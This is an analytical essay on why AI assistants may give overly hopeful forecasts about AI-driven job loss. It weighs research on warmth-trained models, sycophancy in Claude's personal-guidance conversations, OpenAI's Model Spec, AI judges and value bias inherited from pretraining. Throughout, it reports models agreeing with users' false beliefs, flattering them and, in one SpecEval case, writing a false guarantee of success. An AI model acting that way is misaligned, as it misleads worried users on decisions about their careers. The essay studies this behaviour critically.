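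The direction of the errors is clearer in another part of the study, where users stated a false belief in their questions. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' on these questions, and the gap grew only slightly, to 12.1 points, when users also added an emotional statement. In most of these errors, the model agreed with the false belief. If the pattern carried over to questions about jobs, a warm model would be more likely than the original to agree with an accountant who was pessimistic about their prospects.

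Ibrahim and colleagues also used no preference-based fine-tuning, although their starting models had already been post-trained as assistants. They suggest two possible sources of the conflict between warmth and accuracy. Models could learn it during pretraining from human conversations, where kindness and honesty often conflict. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness, and RLHF could then amplify that preference.

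Training may not be necessary to produce these errors. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm, some of the same errors appeared, though the effect was weaker and less consistent. A company that wanted a friendlier chatbot could therefore make its answers less accurate by changing its instructions, without collecting new ratings. Comparing models before and after preference-based fine-tuning wouldn't detect this.

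### Emotional messages to ordinary models

The sadness result compares specially trained models with their originals, so it doesn't establish how much emotion affects an ordinary assistant. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) suggests that the effect is usually small. In the study, adding emotional openings to questions in reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension and social situations mostly changed accuracy only slightly, and stronger emotional wording made little further difference.

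The effects were clearest on the social questions. "Will AI take my job?" is arguably closer to those than to an arithmetic problem, so the small average effect may understate the effect on this question. Accuracy scores also don't measure whether the wrong answers were more hopeful.

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) tested GPT-4 on 156 prompts, 52 of them negatively worded, and had the model rate the tone of its own answers. Only 14 of the negatively worded prompts got a negative answer. The paper calls this an "emotional rebound", which sounds similar to comforting the user.

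However, the paper also reports that 49% of neutral prompts got a positive answer, against 28% of negative ones. If that's right, the model seems to have had a pleasant default tone that negative wording partly reduced. This would make it a poor example of comfort, which should make answers to worried people more positive than answers to everyone else.

Neither reading deserves much confidence, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 14 negative answers to negative prompts and 10 to neutral ones, but only 21 negative answers in total. GPT-4's ratings of its own tone may also be wrong, and an answer can have a pleasant tone and still give a frank forecast.

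In *AI in Mental Health*, Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025) collected 2,880 answers from eight AI systems to questions about depression, anxiety and stress, and scored them with emotion classifiers. Answers about anxiety had an average fear score of 0.974, close to the maximum of 1, while answers about stress were the most optimistic, at 0.755.

Any explanation of anxiety has to mention worry and fear, so a classifier could easily give it a high fear score. An answer that began "I can hear how frightened you are" might also score high, even if it went on to say that the user's job was safe. High fear scores therefore don't show that the systems frightened anxious people. To study comfort about jobs, a researcher would have to score an answer's forecast separately from its emotional language.

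### Personal guidance from Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the largest body of evidence on how an assistant treats people with personal problems. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

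Another Claude model rated each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rates were higher for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), which Anthropic describes as the exceptions.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the sycophancy rate in career conversations. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total and had a 25% sycophancy rate, so they account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points of overall sycophancy. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), they were about three times as common as spirituality conversations, which would therefore make up about 4% of the total and contribute about 1.5 points. The remaining 4.5 points are spread over the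 other 84% of conversations, an average rate of about 5%. The career rate could be higher than this average, but it would be only about 17% even if all the remaining sycophancy were in career conversations.

So Claude probably wasn't very sycophantic about careers, but it may or may not have been too comforting. If a worried user said that AI was about to end their career, and Claude replied that they were being too pessimistic, the classifier might well count this as healthy disagreement, even if the user was right. The test of frankness might catch some of these cases, but only if the judging model classified the hopeful answer as wrong.

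The sample may also miss the most relevant questions, because Anthropic excluded requests for objective information and general opinions. "Will AI replace accountants?" probably wouldn't qualify as guidance, although "Should I leave accountancy?" would.

Sycophancy was more common when users pushed back against Claude's advice (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Anthropic thinks this is partly because of empathy, since it's harder for the model to stay neutral when it has heard only one side of a story. If an accountant replied, "No, you don't understand, they've already cut half my team", a model that gave in would give a more alarming answer. That answer might also be more accurate, since the cuts are real evidence.

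#### Retraining and its limits

Anthropic then tried to reduce Claude's sycophancy about relationships. It identified the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for the model. This appears to be a form of preference-based fine-tuning with a model as the judge, and its aim was the opposite of the effect the hypothesis describes.

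To test the new models, the company used real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder for the model to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across guidance as a whole, although the new training conversations were all about relationships.

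Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to this training, because many other things changed between the two models. The choice of test conversations could also favor the newer model. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, a new model that failed equally often, but in different conversations, would still look better.

A company that grades its model with another of its own models also risks using a judge that shares the habits it is supposed to detect. If both copies of Claude tended to rate hopeful career advice as simply good advice, the training would reward it and the test would not flag it. The company checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, but those users may not be typical of worried workers.

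Outside researchers can help with this, though their access is limited so far. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An independent group studying comfort would ideally write its own definition of an overly hopeful answer and use a judge from another company.

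### How anxious users are

If models give hopeful answers only to distressed people, how much this affects the overall pattern depends on how many distressed people ask. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In 17,004, the user seemed to be discussing how technology affects jobs, careers or the future of work. A model rated each of these users from 1, highly pessimistic about AI's effect on work, to 5, highly optimistic.

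| Rating | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| 1, highly pessimistic | 0.4% |
| 2, moderately pessimistic | 1.8% |
| 3, neutral or mixed | 34.6% |
| 4, moderately optimistic | 45.0% |
| 5, highly optimistic | 18.3% |

About 63% of users therefore counted as optimistic and 2%, or roughly 370 conversations, as pessimistic. By contrast, two-thirds of workers in the Ipsos poll expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country.

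Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that reassuring answers are better explained by models agreeing with users than by models comforting them. Agreeing with users would reassure the 63% and alarm only the 2%, while comforting the pessimists would change very few answers.

But the scale measures optimism rather than anxiety. Someone who wrote "I use AI every day and it's brilliant, but I'm scared for my job" might get a 3 for mixed views. That middle category also includes uncertainty, which often makes people anxious. If many of the 34.6% were worried, the 2% could greatly understate how much comfort matters.

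The selection of conversations was also broad. One in 15 seems like a lot for serious discussion of AI's effect on work. Some of these users may have been planning an AI business or asking for help with an AI tool, and a model could have classified their enthusiasm as optimism about jobs. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so Claude's answers could have affected how optimistic its users seemed. A user who arrived worried and left reassured might have sounded optimistic by the end.

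The researchers couldn't check any of this against the conversations themselves, because Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only grouped results to protect users' privacy. They had refined their rating instructions on a small set of public conversations, 10 for each characteristic they measured. Only about 2% of the relevant conversations involved pessimists, so a sample of 10 could easily contain none.

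A habit of comforting users could still affect a model's answers about jobs even if worried workers are rare. The model might learn to soothe people from conversations about illness or breakups, then do the same when someone mentions redundancy. Sycophancy fell across all kinds of guidance after Anthropic's relationship training, which is at least compatible with habits spreading between subjects in this way. Nobody appears to have tested whether the habit of comforting people spreads to forecasts about work.

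### Comfort with an accurate forecast

A defender of warm assistants could reply that none of this requires a choice between kindness and accuracy. Suppose a junior accountant in the UK has written that most of their work is routine data entry, and that they lie awake worrying about AI. A good answer might be:

> I'm sorry this is costing you sleep. I can't promise your job is safe, and I'd take the risk seriously, because firms are trying to automate work like routine data entry. In a 2026 survey of 35 mid-sized UK firms, 68% expected AI to reduce demand for some early-career accountants. But 83% agreed that it wouldn't directly mean fewer roles overall, so there may be other work to move into. You don't need to fix this tonight. Tomorrow, you could ask your manager which of your tasks the firm plans to automate, and we can plan from there.

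The first sentence and "You don't need to fix this tonight" provide most of the comfort. Deleting them would make the answer colder but leave the forecast unchanged.

Comfort can be hard to separate from forecast. A strict grader might call even this answer reassuring, because a plan makes the risk look manageable. That is a fault only if the plan wouldn't help. If the manager didn't know what the firm would automate, or the other roles were already full, the suggestion would give the accountant false hope even though it contained no false statements.

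Some evidence suggests that tone and content affect users separately. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, who tested 11 AI systems and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the researchers' experiments, about 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, and an overly affirming chatbot left them more convinced that they were right. Lee said that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference. If forecasts work the same way, making a chatbot less gushing but leaving "you'll probably be fine" in its answers would fix very little.

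Training a model to give answers like the example is probably harder than writing such an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on warm replies that were supposed to contain exactly the same facts as the originals, and the models still became less accurate. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies, so some of the others may have lost accuracy. But the result suggests that a developer can't assume a model trained on kind, truthful answers will learn both qualities.

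Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. It is still unclear whether either approach would work. Both seem particularly hard to apply to career advice, because raters can see at once that an answer is kind but can't yet check its forecast.

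## The view that rules against alarming or negative content tilt the answers

If a written rule led raters or AI judges to mark down bad news about jobs, the model would give rosier answers to all users, not only anxious ones. Even a general instruction not to upset people might have this effect if they treated bleak job forecasts as upsetting.

### Four things a rule might penalize

Suppose an American bookkeeping clerk asks, "Which bookkeeping certificate should I take?" and gets this invented answer:

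> I wouldn't take one, because you'd be spending money on a shrinking occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035.

The figure is real, but the answer could still lose marks for false alarm, distressing tone, unrequested pessimism or discouraging advice.

A rule against false alarm sensibly targets exaggerated danger. This answer doesn't exaggerate, but a rater who hadn't seen the projection might think it did.

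Distressing tone is mostly a matter of wording. "You'd be spending money on a shrinking occupation" is curt, and a kinder sentence could give the same forecast. But the kinder version would still lose marks if the rater found the news itself distressing.

A rater could also mark the pessimistic projection as off topic, because the clerk asked which certificate to take, not whether the occupation had a future. Without the projection, the clerk would get a pleasant and accurate list of courses that left out the information most likely to change their mind.

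A rater might also dislike "I wouldn't take one" because it discourages someone from studying. The rater may have a point, since employers will still have to replace clerks who leave, and a certificate could help this person get one of those jobs. But the discouraging advice would be more useful if the course were expensive and local employers were cutting staff.

Only one of these four rules, the one against false alarm, is about truth. A rater applying any of the others can mark down an accurate answer even while accepting every figure in it.

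### What the published documents ask for

Early instructions to raters were broad. OpenAI asked raters for InstructGPT (2022) to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and counted psychological harm as harm. A rater could have taken that as a reason to mark down a frightening forecast, although the demand for truthfulness was a reason not to. DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot (2022) and Meta's guidelines for Llama 2 (2023) restricted medical, legal and financial advice. A cautious rater might have applied those restrictions to career advice too, which would have discouraged blunt recommendations, whether alarming or reassuring.

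OpenAI (2025) now sets out its rules for model behavior in a public document, the Model Spec. The table covers the parts of the October 2025 edition most relevant to bad news.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks for | Likely effect on an accurate but bleak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No deliberate untruths, and no withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding | Protects it |
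| Flattery | Facts that stay the same however the user phrases the question | Protects it |
| Uncertainty | More explicit caution when the stakes are high, in ordinary words rather than percentages | Softens it, but softens hopeful answers too |
| Optimism | A generally hopeful attitude without sugar-coating | Could help or hurt it |
| Warmth | Frank, genuine friendliness | Hurts it if the wording is curt |

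OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention changes to only one of these five subjects, the handling of false premises. The other changes concern teenagers and a few other matters.

The Spec also gives examples of good and bad replies, including some to a question similar to the accountant's. A user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a lie meant to reduce the user's anxiety. The approved reply is sympathetic but makes no prediction. By that standard, "I'm sure you'll be fine" would be an unacceptable reply to a worried accountant.

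In another example, a user announces that they've got into law school, and OpenAI marks down a reply that congratulates them but adds that law school is a lot of work. The approved reply only celebrates. This comes close to penalizing unrequested pessimism. A judge who generalized from it might also mark down a reply that congratulated a new accountancy trainee and then mentioned falling demand for juniors. But if the trainee were still choosing between careers, leaving out the falling demand could break the rule against withholding important information.

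The clause closest to technological unemployment comes under the heading "Be rationally optimistic". OpenAI wants the assistant to draw inspiration from how "progress and technology have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". That is a broad claim about economic history, and a model could easily treat it as an answer to whether automation destroys jobs. But OpenAI also says that the assistant doesn't have to put a cheerful spin on things and shouldn't overly soften its responses.

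None of these clauses penalizes pessimism about the economy, though the one on innovation gives the assistant a reason for hope.

Conflicts between the clauses are harder to settle. OpenAI gives each part of the Spec a level of authority, and honesty has a higher level than warmth. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies that would go against the user's interests. But the optimism clause has the same level as honesty, so the ranking wouldn't help a judge who thought the two conflicted.

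Anthropic relies more on explanation. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of *Claude’s constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its model to have. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from a simple list of rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the constitution gives Claude advice on difficult tradeoffs, such as balancing honesty with compassion.

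The constitution's honesty standard rules out even white lies but exempts what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi sympathizes with such strict codes but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

A judge who valued compassion could still tilt the answers without breaking any rule about honesty. If two answers gave the same facts, the judge might prefer the one that put the hopeful figure first.

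### A scoring example

The clauses above carry no numerical weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. A blunt answer gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone. A soothing answer gets 4 for accuracy and 5 for tone. If $w$ is the weight on tone and the rest goes to accuracy, the totals are

$$\text{blunt} = 5(1-w) + 2w = 5 - 3w$$

$$\text{soothing} = 4(1-w) + 5w = 4 + w$$

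With a 40% weight on tone, the soothing answer scores 4.4 and the blunt answer 3.8. At 25% both score 4.25, and below that the blunt answer scores higher. The rubric could therefore give accuracy more weight than tone and still favor the less accurate answer, because the answers differ by three points on tone and only one on accuracy.

The result is more lopsided if the judge only has to pick a winner. At a tone weight of 26%, the soothing answer leads by just 0.04 points, but a judge that always chose the higher total would choose it every time. At 24%, the same judge would always choose the blunt answer. Real judges are less consistent, but a small change in a rubric could still have a large effect on the preference data.

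The example also assumes that the judge can identify the more accurate answer, which it often can't do for a ten-year forecast about accountants. If it gave both answers 4 for accuracy, the soothing one would win at any tone weight above zero. This is probably the strongest argument for the explanation, because the judge can assess an answer's tone from the text but not whether its forecast is accurate.

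A third answer, as accurate as the blunt one and as kind as the soothing one, would score 5 at any weight and could beat both. A rule about tone therefore needn't favor optimism if the model can write such answers. But it could if the judge marks down the bad news along with the wording. If the judge gave the third answer only 3 for tone because the forecast was upsetting, that answer would score 4.2 with tone weighted at 40% and lose to the soothing one.

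### How an AI judge applies a written rule

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that uses an AI judge, with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. After the model under test answers a prompt, the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. It gives a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. The test repeats the scoring five times and takes the median, which must be 6 or 7 to count as compliant.

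This procedure evaluates finished models and doesn't train them. But a judge could produce training data in much the same way, with its scores or choices feeding into the reward.

The rubric matters because general principles leave room for interpretation. Guo and Wolfe think that the Spec should be enough in theory, but they found that adding a rubric made the grading more accurate. They checked the rubrics by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels of whether hypothetical answers were compliant. Without a rubric, a judge grading an answer about accountants might reward either a hopeful forecast or a frank one with a useful plan, depending on how it interpreted "hopeful".

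The examples that illustrate a general rule can also affect answers on other subjects. In OpenAI's example under the optimism heading, a user complains of being bad at drawing faces. OpenAI rejects "I bet you're better than you think" and approves a reply that admits faces are hard and suggests exercises. A model might learn to acknowledge the difficulty and then offer some steps. That works for drawing, because practice helps. For an accountant, the same pattern could produce "The work is changing, and you can adapt", followed by a course recommendation, whether or not the course would protect the job.

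In its account of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently than the company wanted in new situations. This makes it hard to predict a model's forecasts about employment from examples about drawing or law school. The effects of training can also spread in helpful ways, as they may have after Anthropic's training on relationship advice.

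The best evidence on the optimism clause shows a model breaking it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents. It generated prompts to test each statement and used language models to judge the answers. In one prompt, a student who kept failing asked for a message that guaranteed exam success to anyone who stayed hopeful, with no mention of practical steps. GPT-4.1 complied and wrote that success was bound to come, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

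Even this violation is debatable, because the student explicitly asked for a guarantee, and the October 2025 Spec lets users override the optimism clause with an explicit request. It is also a single example, old and deliberately difficult. But it counts slightly against the idea that written rules cause false hope, because *SpecEval* tested the model against a rule that warns against false hope. If assistants are too reassuring about jobs, they may be disobeying their developers' documents.

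Models that follow the Spec more closely might then be more frank. Guo and Wolfe report that compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a peak of 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. These figures are weak evidence about job forecasts because the test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec it covers. A judge that works from the Spec would also have trouble detecting bias in the Spec. If it took the sentence about innovation as established history, it could grade an overly hopeful forecast as fully compliant.

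### Rules that make answers gloomier

Caution could also make answers more alarming. OpenAI asks for heightened caution when a mistake could seriously harm the user, and losing a career is a serious harm. A judge following that instruction might prefer an answer that told the accountant to build savings and look for other work, even if the risk was modest. The rule against withholding information would also favor telling the bookkeeping clerk about the projected 6% fall.

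OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst kind, below a hedged wrong answer and below no answer. "You'll be fine" and "Your job is doomed" are both confident forecasts, so both are risky. A model that learned to hedge would more often say "it might" in place of either. This would make its forecast too reassuring if the evidence showed that job losses were very likely, and too alarming if it showed they were very unlikely.

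The Spec's advice against percentages by default adds to the difficulty. "AI might take your job" could mean a 5% or a 50% risk. One accountant could find it alarming and another comforting, and a researcher would struggle to compare it with a yardstick.

Warnings can also be reassuring. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to save for a home asks for help writing a resignation letter, and the approved reply includes a warning about the danger of quitting without another income. A similar reply to an accountant who wants to leave the profession before AI shrinks it would focus on the risks of leaving. The advice would sound gloomy, but it would treat the current job as the safe choice.

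Caution rules therefore don't clearly tilt answers toward either reassurance or warning overall. Their effect would depend on whether judges worried more about frightening people needlessly or about failing to warn them. Rewording a rule and retraining the model would help show which worry was stronger, but the documents alone can't.

### Whether developers have a commercial motive

OpenAI sells the technology that users are asking about, so it has an interest in people believing that AI will create opportunities. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's notice *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025) summarizes an Atlantic article in which the journalist Vauhini Vara examined the Spec. In the passage that appears in Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, Vara writes that OpenAI quietly added the sentence about innovation in September 2025, and that it seems to clash with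 the company's call for an objective point of view.

OpenAI's release notes for September 12, 2025 fit that date, since they mention expanded principles for the assistant's default personality. The heading is older, since *SpecEval* quotes it from the April 2025 edition, along with the statement that the assistant needn't put a cheerful spin on things.

Some of OpenAI's stated goals concern its own interests. The 2024 Spec included the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI", which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Neither goal mentions employment, and concern for reputation could favor either alarming or reassuring answers. A chatbot would bring bad publicity if it frightened millions of workers or if it told people to stay in jobs that then disappeared.

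Other commitments by OpenAI count against the commercial explanation. The company has pledged to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue, and it approves of replies that criticize it when a user asks for criticism. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents an earlier edition of the spec, which tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. But a company could break such promises, and a model could have a bias that served its developer without anyone planning it.

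No document here shows that OpenAI wrote the innovation sentence to protect its sales, so the commercial motive is only a hypothesis. Dozens of people from research, legal, communications and other teams have contributed text to the Spec. Some may believe that technology tends to create opportunities, and they would have written much the same sentence without any commercial motive.

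## The view that the optimism comes from pretraining text

The belief that technology creates opportunities is much older than the Model Spec and probably appears many times in a large sample of writing about automation. The fourth of the five explanations is that a language model picks up the belief from such writing as it learns to predict text. If so, the assistant would reassure the accountant even if nobody had ever compared two of its answers.

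### How a familiar story could become a forecast

Suppose a base model is given the opening "People once feared that spreadsheets would put accountants out of work, but". The most likely continuation is probably some version of "accountants found other things to do". The model can produce this by following the way such sentences tend to end, without analyzing the labor market. If the same pattern shapes an assistant's answer to "Will AI take my job as an accountant?", that answer will be reassuring too.

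*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how common the story is on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many prominent technologists. The researchers used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the podcast. Of 120 conclusions about employment, 66 were optimistic, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral. The most common optimistic argument, made by 17 speakers, was that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work. Another was that new jobs have historically made up for lost ones. Both arguments can be roughly summarized as "The work is changing, and you can adapt."

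If we leave out the neutral conclusions, a base model that reproduced these proportions exactly would give a reassuring answer 65% of the time. RLHF could also take a model from 50% to 65% if raters chose the reassuring answer in 65% of mixed pairs at $\beta = 1$, or in only 53% at $\beta = 5$. Someone who saw only the finished assistant couldn't tell which of these had happened.

The outlook in a base model's output depends on the text it is continuing. Its continuation of a union leaflet would probably describe a different future for accountants than its continuation of a recruiter's brochure. So the overall balance of the pretraining text may matter less than the kind of text an assistant's answers resemble.

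*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found a similar pattern with brands. The base model of Tulu 3 continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The model had already learned, before fine-tuning, that recommendations and descriptions tend to name different products.

If people who write career advice are more hopeful than people who write news, a base model might sound gloomy when it continues a news story and cheerful when it continues an advice column. Post-training would then make the assistant more reassuring just by teaching it to give advice, even if neither the example answers nor the raters favored optimism. This seems to me the strongest form of the pretraining explanation, though nobody appears to have tested it with questions about jobs.

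### What people have written about automation

Older news coverage fits the explanation fairly well. In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) studied articles on AI and automation published in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. They used software to sort about 10,000 articles by topic and analyzed 1,039 by hand. Work was among the most prominent topics, and the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic.

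However, optimism about a technology isn't always optimism about jobs. An article could praise a warehouse robot and mention the people it replaced only in passing. The tone of coverage also seems to have changed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes an analysis of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 which found that largely optimistic coverage of AI became more critical.

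Recent American news fits this view less well. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the moral of each of 12,924 articles published by 12 English-language news organizations between January 2022 and September 2024. About 8,900 of the articles were mainly about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. North American articles about AI stressed risk, skepticism and greed, while those from China, India and the Middle East gave more space to progress and cooperation.

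A model that learned mainly from recent American news might therefore have learned more caution than hope about AI. But North American news was negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of its comparison articles, so its AI coverage was relatively positive. It's unclear whether a model would learn the absolute tone of AI coverage or its tone relative to other news.

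Some writing about work is more hopeful because of its intended audience. Bräuer and Cordes (2025), in *Media Frames of Robotics and Work*, examined the titles of 63 German-language newspaper articles and found that they mostly presented robots as a solution to a shortage of skilled workers. Duffy, Prahl and Ling, in *The inexorable rise of the robots*, found that trade journals treated the spread of workplace machinery as inevitable. A manager who can't fill a vacancy may find both messages encouraging, but someone who already does the job may not. A model that learned from business writing could repeat the manager's optimism to the worker.

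The people an article quotes also influence how optimistic it sounds, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024). The paper cites research on six British outlets in which industry led the debate about AI, ahead of academics and politicians.

During 2026, technology executives moved from predicting heavy job losses to predicting new work, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had warned that whole categories of jobs would disappear, said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the rapid loss of white-collar work. Jeff Bezos predicted a labor shortage. The article suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings gave the companies a reason to sound hopeful.

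If executives' statements had much influence, a base model trained on text up to late 2026 should be more reassuring than one trained on text up to 2025. The difference would probably be small, because the newer model's text would still include decades of older writing, and much of the new writing would quote the executives skeptically, as The Next Web does. Comparing finished assistants from the two years wouldn't test this well, because their developers would have changed the post-training too.

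All these studies cover only a small part of a base model's training text, which also includes forums, fiction, textbooks and code. The most useful figure would be the ratio of reassuring to alarming passages about job loss in a whole pretraining collection, but no one seems to have published it. Researchers could count these passages where the text is public. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in open training collections to study models' statements about themselves.

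Its results also give a reason not to rely on counts of how often an idea appears in pretraining text. The researchers tracked an OLMo base model through four trillion tokens of text that should have taught it the behavior they were studying, but the behavior didn't increase. A story about jobs could likewise be common in the text and still have little effect on a model's answers.

### Reward models inherit values from pretraining

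The best evidence that pretraining leaves lasting preferences comes from reward models, which start out as pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, to see how much of the original model remains after training on human comparisons.

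The researchers take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", pair it with each token in the reward model's vocabulary, and rank the tokens by the score each pair receives. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers exactly, without sampling.

The main comparison used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It measured how the models ranked words from lists compiled by psychologists. Some words concerned agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

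When asked about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher than Llama models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, 5 of the 10 top-scoring tokens for Gemma concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

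#### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models, small Llama and Gemma models, gave to the same words. The split appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions tuned as assistants, which places the difference before post-training.

They also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives

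$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two models' probabilities for answer $y$, and $c(x)$ depends only on the question. The result is the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

A word that neither model would use can have a huge ratio, so the researchers weighted each logarithm by the word's average probability in the two models. To turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, the reward would have to score "Freedom" highest and "Love" almost lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

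#### Retraining on the same comparisons

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted.

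The researchers repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others with the largest amount of data.

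The gap was also striking in a pair of public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved its values as well. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary training on that many comparisons would leave the gap in place.

The retraining doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Meta and Google had already post-trained the two starting models. This is less worrying because the pretrained versions show a matching split. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are also very different from employment forecasts. A reassuring answer could appeal to agency ("You can retrain") or to communion ("your colleagues will support you"). The study shows that a reward model can inherit a preference, but not that any has inherited one for hopeful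 answers about jobs.

#### Why the two causes are hard to separate

If reward models do inherit such a preference, pretraining affects both the language model's initial probabilities and the scores that RLHF uses to adjust them.

Suppose raters are indifferent between reassuring and alarming answers, but the reward model has inherited a gap of 0.2 in favor of reassurance. The language model starts at 65%, as in the podcast example. At $\beta = 5$, training raises that to 83%. A researcher who compared the model before and after RLHF would see an 18-point rise and might well blame the raters. Hiring different raters wouldn't remove the reward model's gap, but collecting many more comparisons might.

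AI judges raise the same difficulty, since they also began as base models. Developers can build the reward model on a different base model from the assistant's, so the two might inherit opposite preferences. The assistant's outlook could then stay the same after training because two opposing effects had cancelled out.

### A base model that approves weak research

A more direct check is to give a base model and its tuned version the same task. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with judgments of research quality in *SoundnessBench*. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, removed the results and used the original reviewers' scores to label each proposal's methods as sound or weak. Twelve tuned models then judged the proposals and, on average, approved 74% of the weak ones.

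Ho and colleagues suspected that tuning might have made the models too agreeable, so they compared the base and tuned versions of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The base version recognized 19.0% of the weak proposals and the tuned version 19.2%. The two versions also approved the sound proposals at almost the same rate, 92.5% and 92.8%. In this case, tuning doesn't seem to have caused the optimism.

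The two versions showed no difference under the ordinary prompt, but they responded differently to a stricter one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous. Under the stricter prompt, the base model approved only 3.4% of the sound proposals and the tuned model 17.2%, so post-training had changed how the model followed the instruction.

This comparison covers one pair of models from one family, and the task was to judge machine learning research. A proposal is also written to persuade, whereas the accountant asks a question without arguing for an answer. A model could overrate researchers' proposals and still give sensible forecasts about employment.

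The base model may also have learned patterns from synthetic pretraining text written by earlier assistants. If raters' preferences had made those assistants too agreeable, the base model could show the same tendency before its own preference training began.

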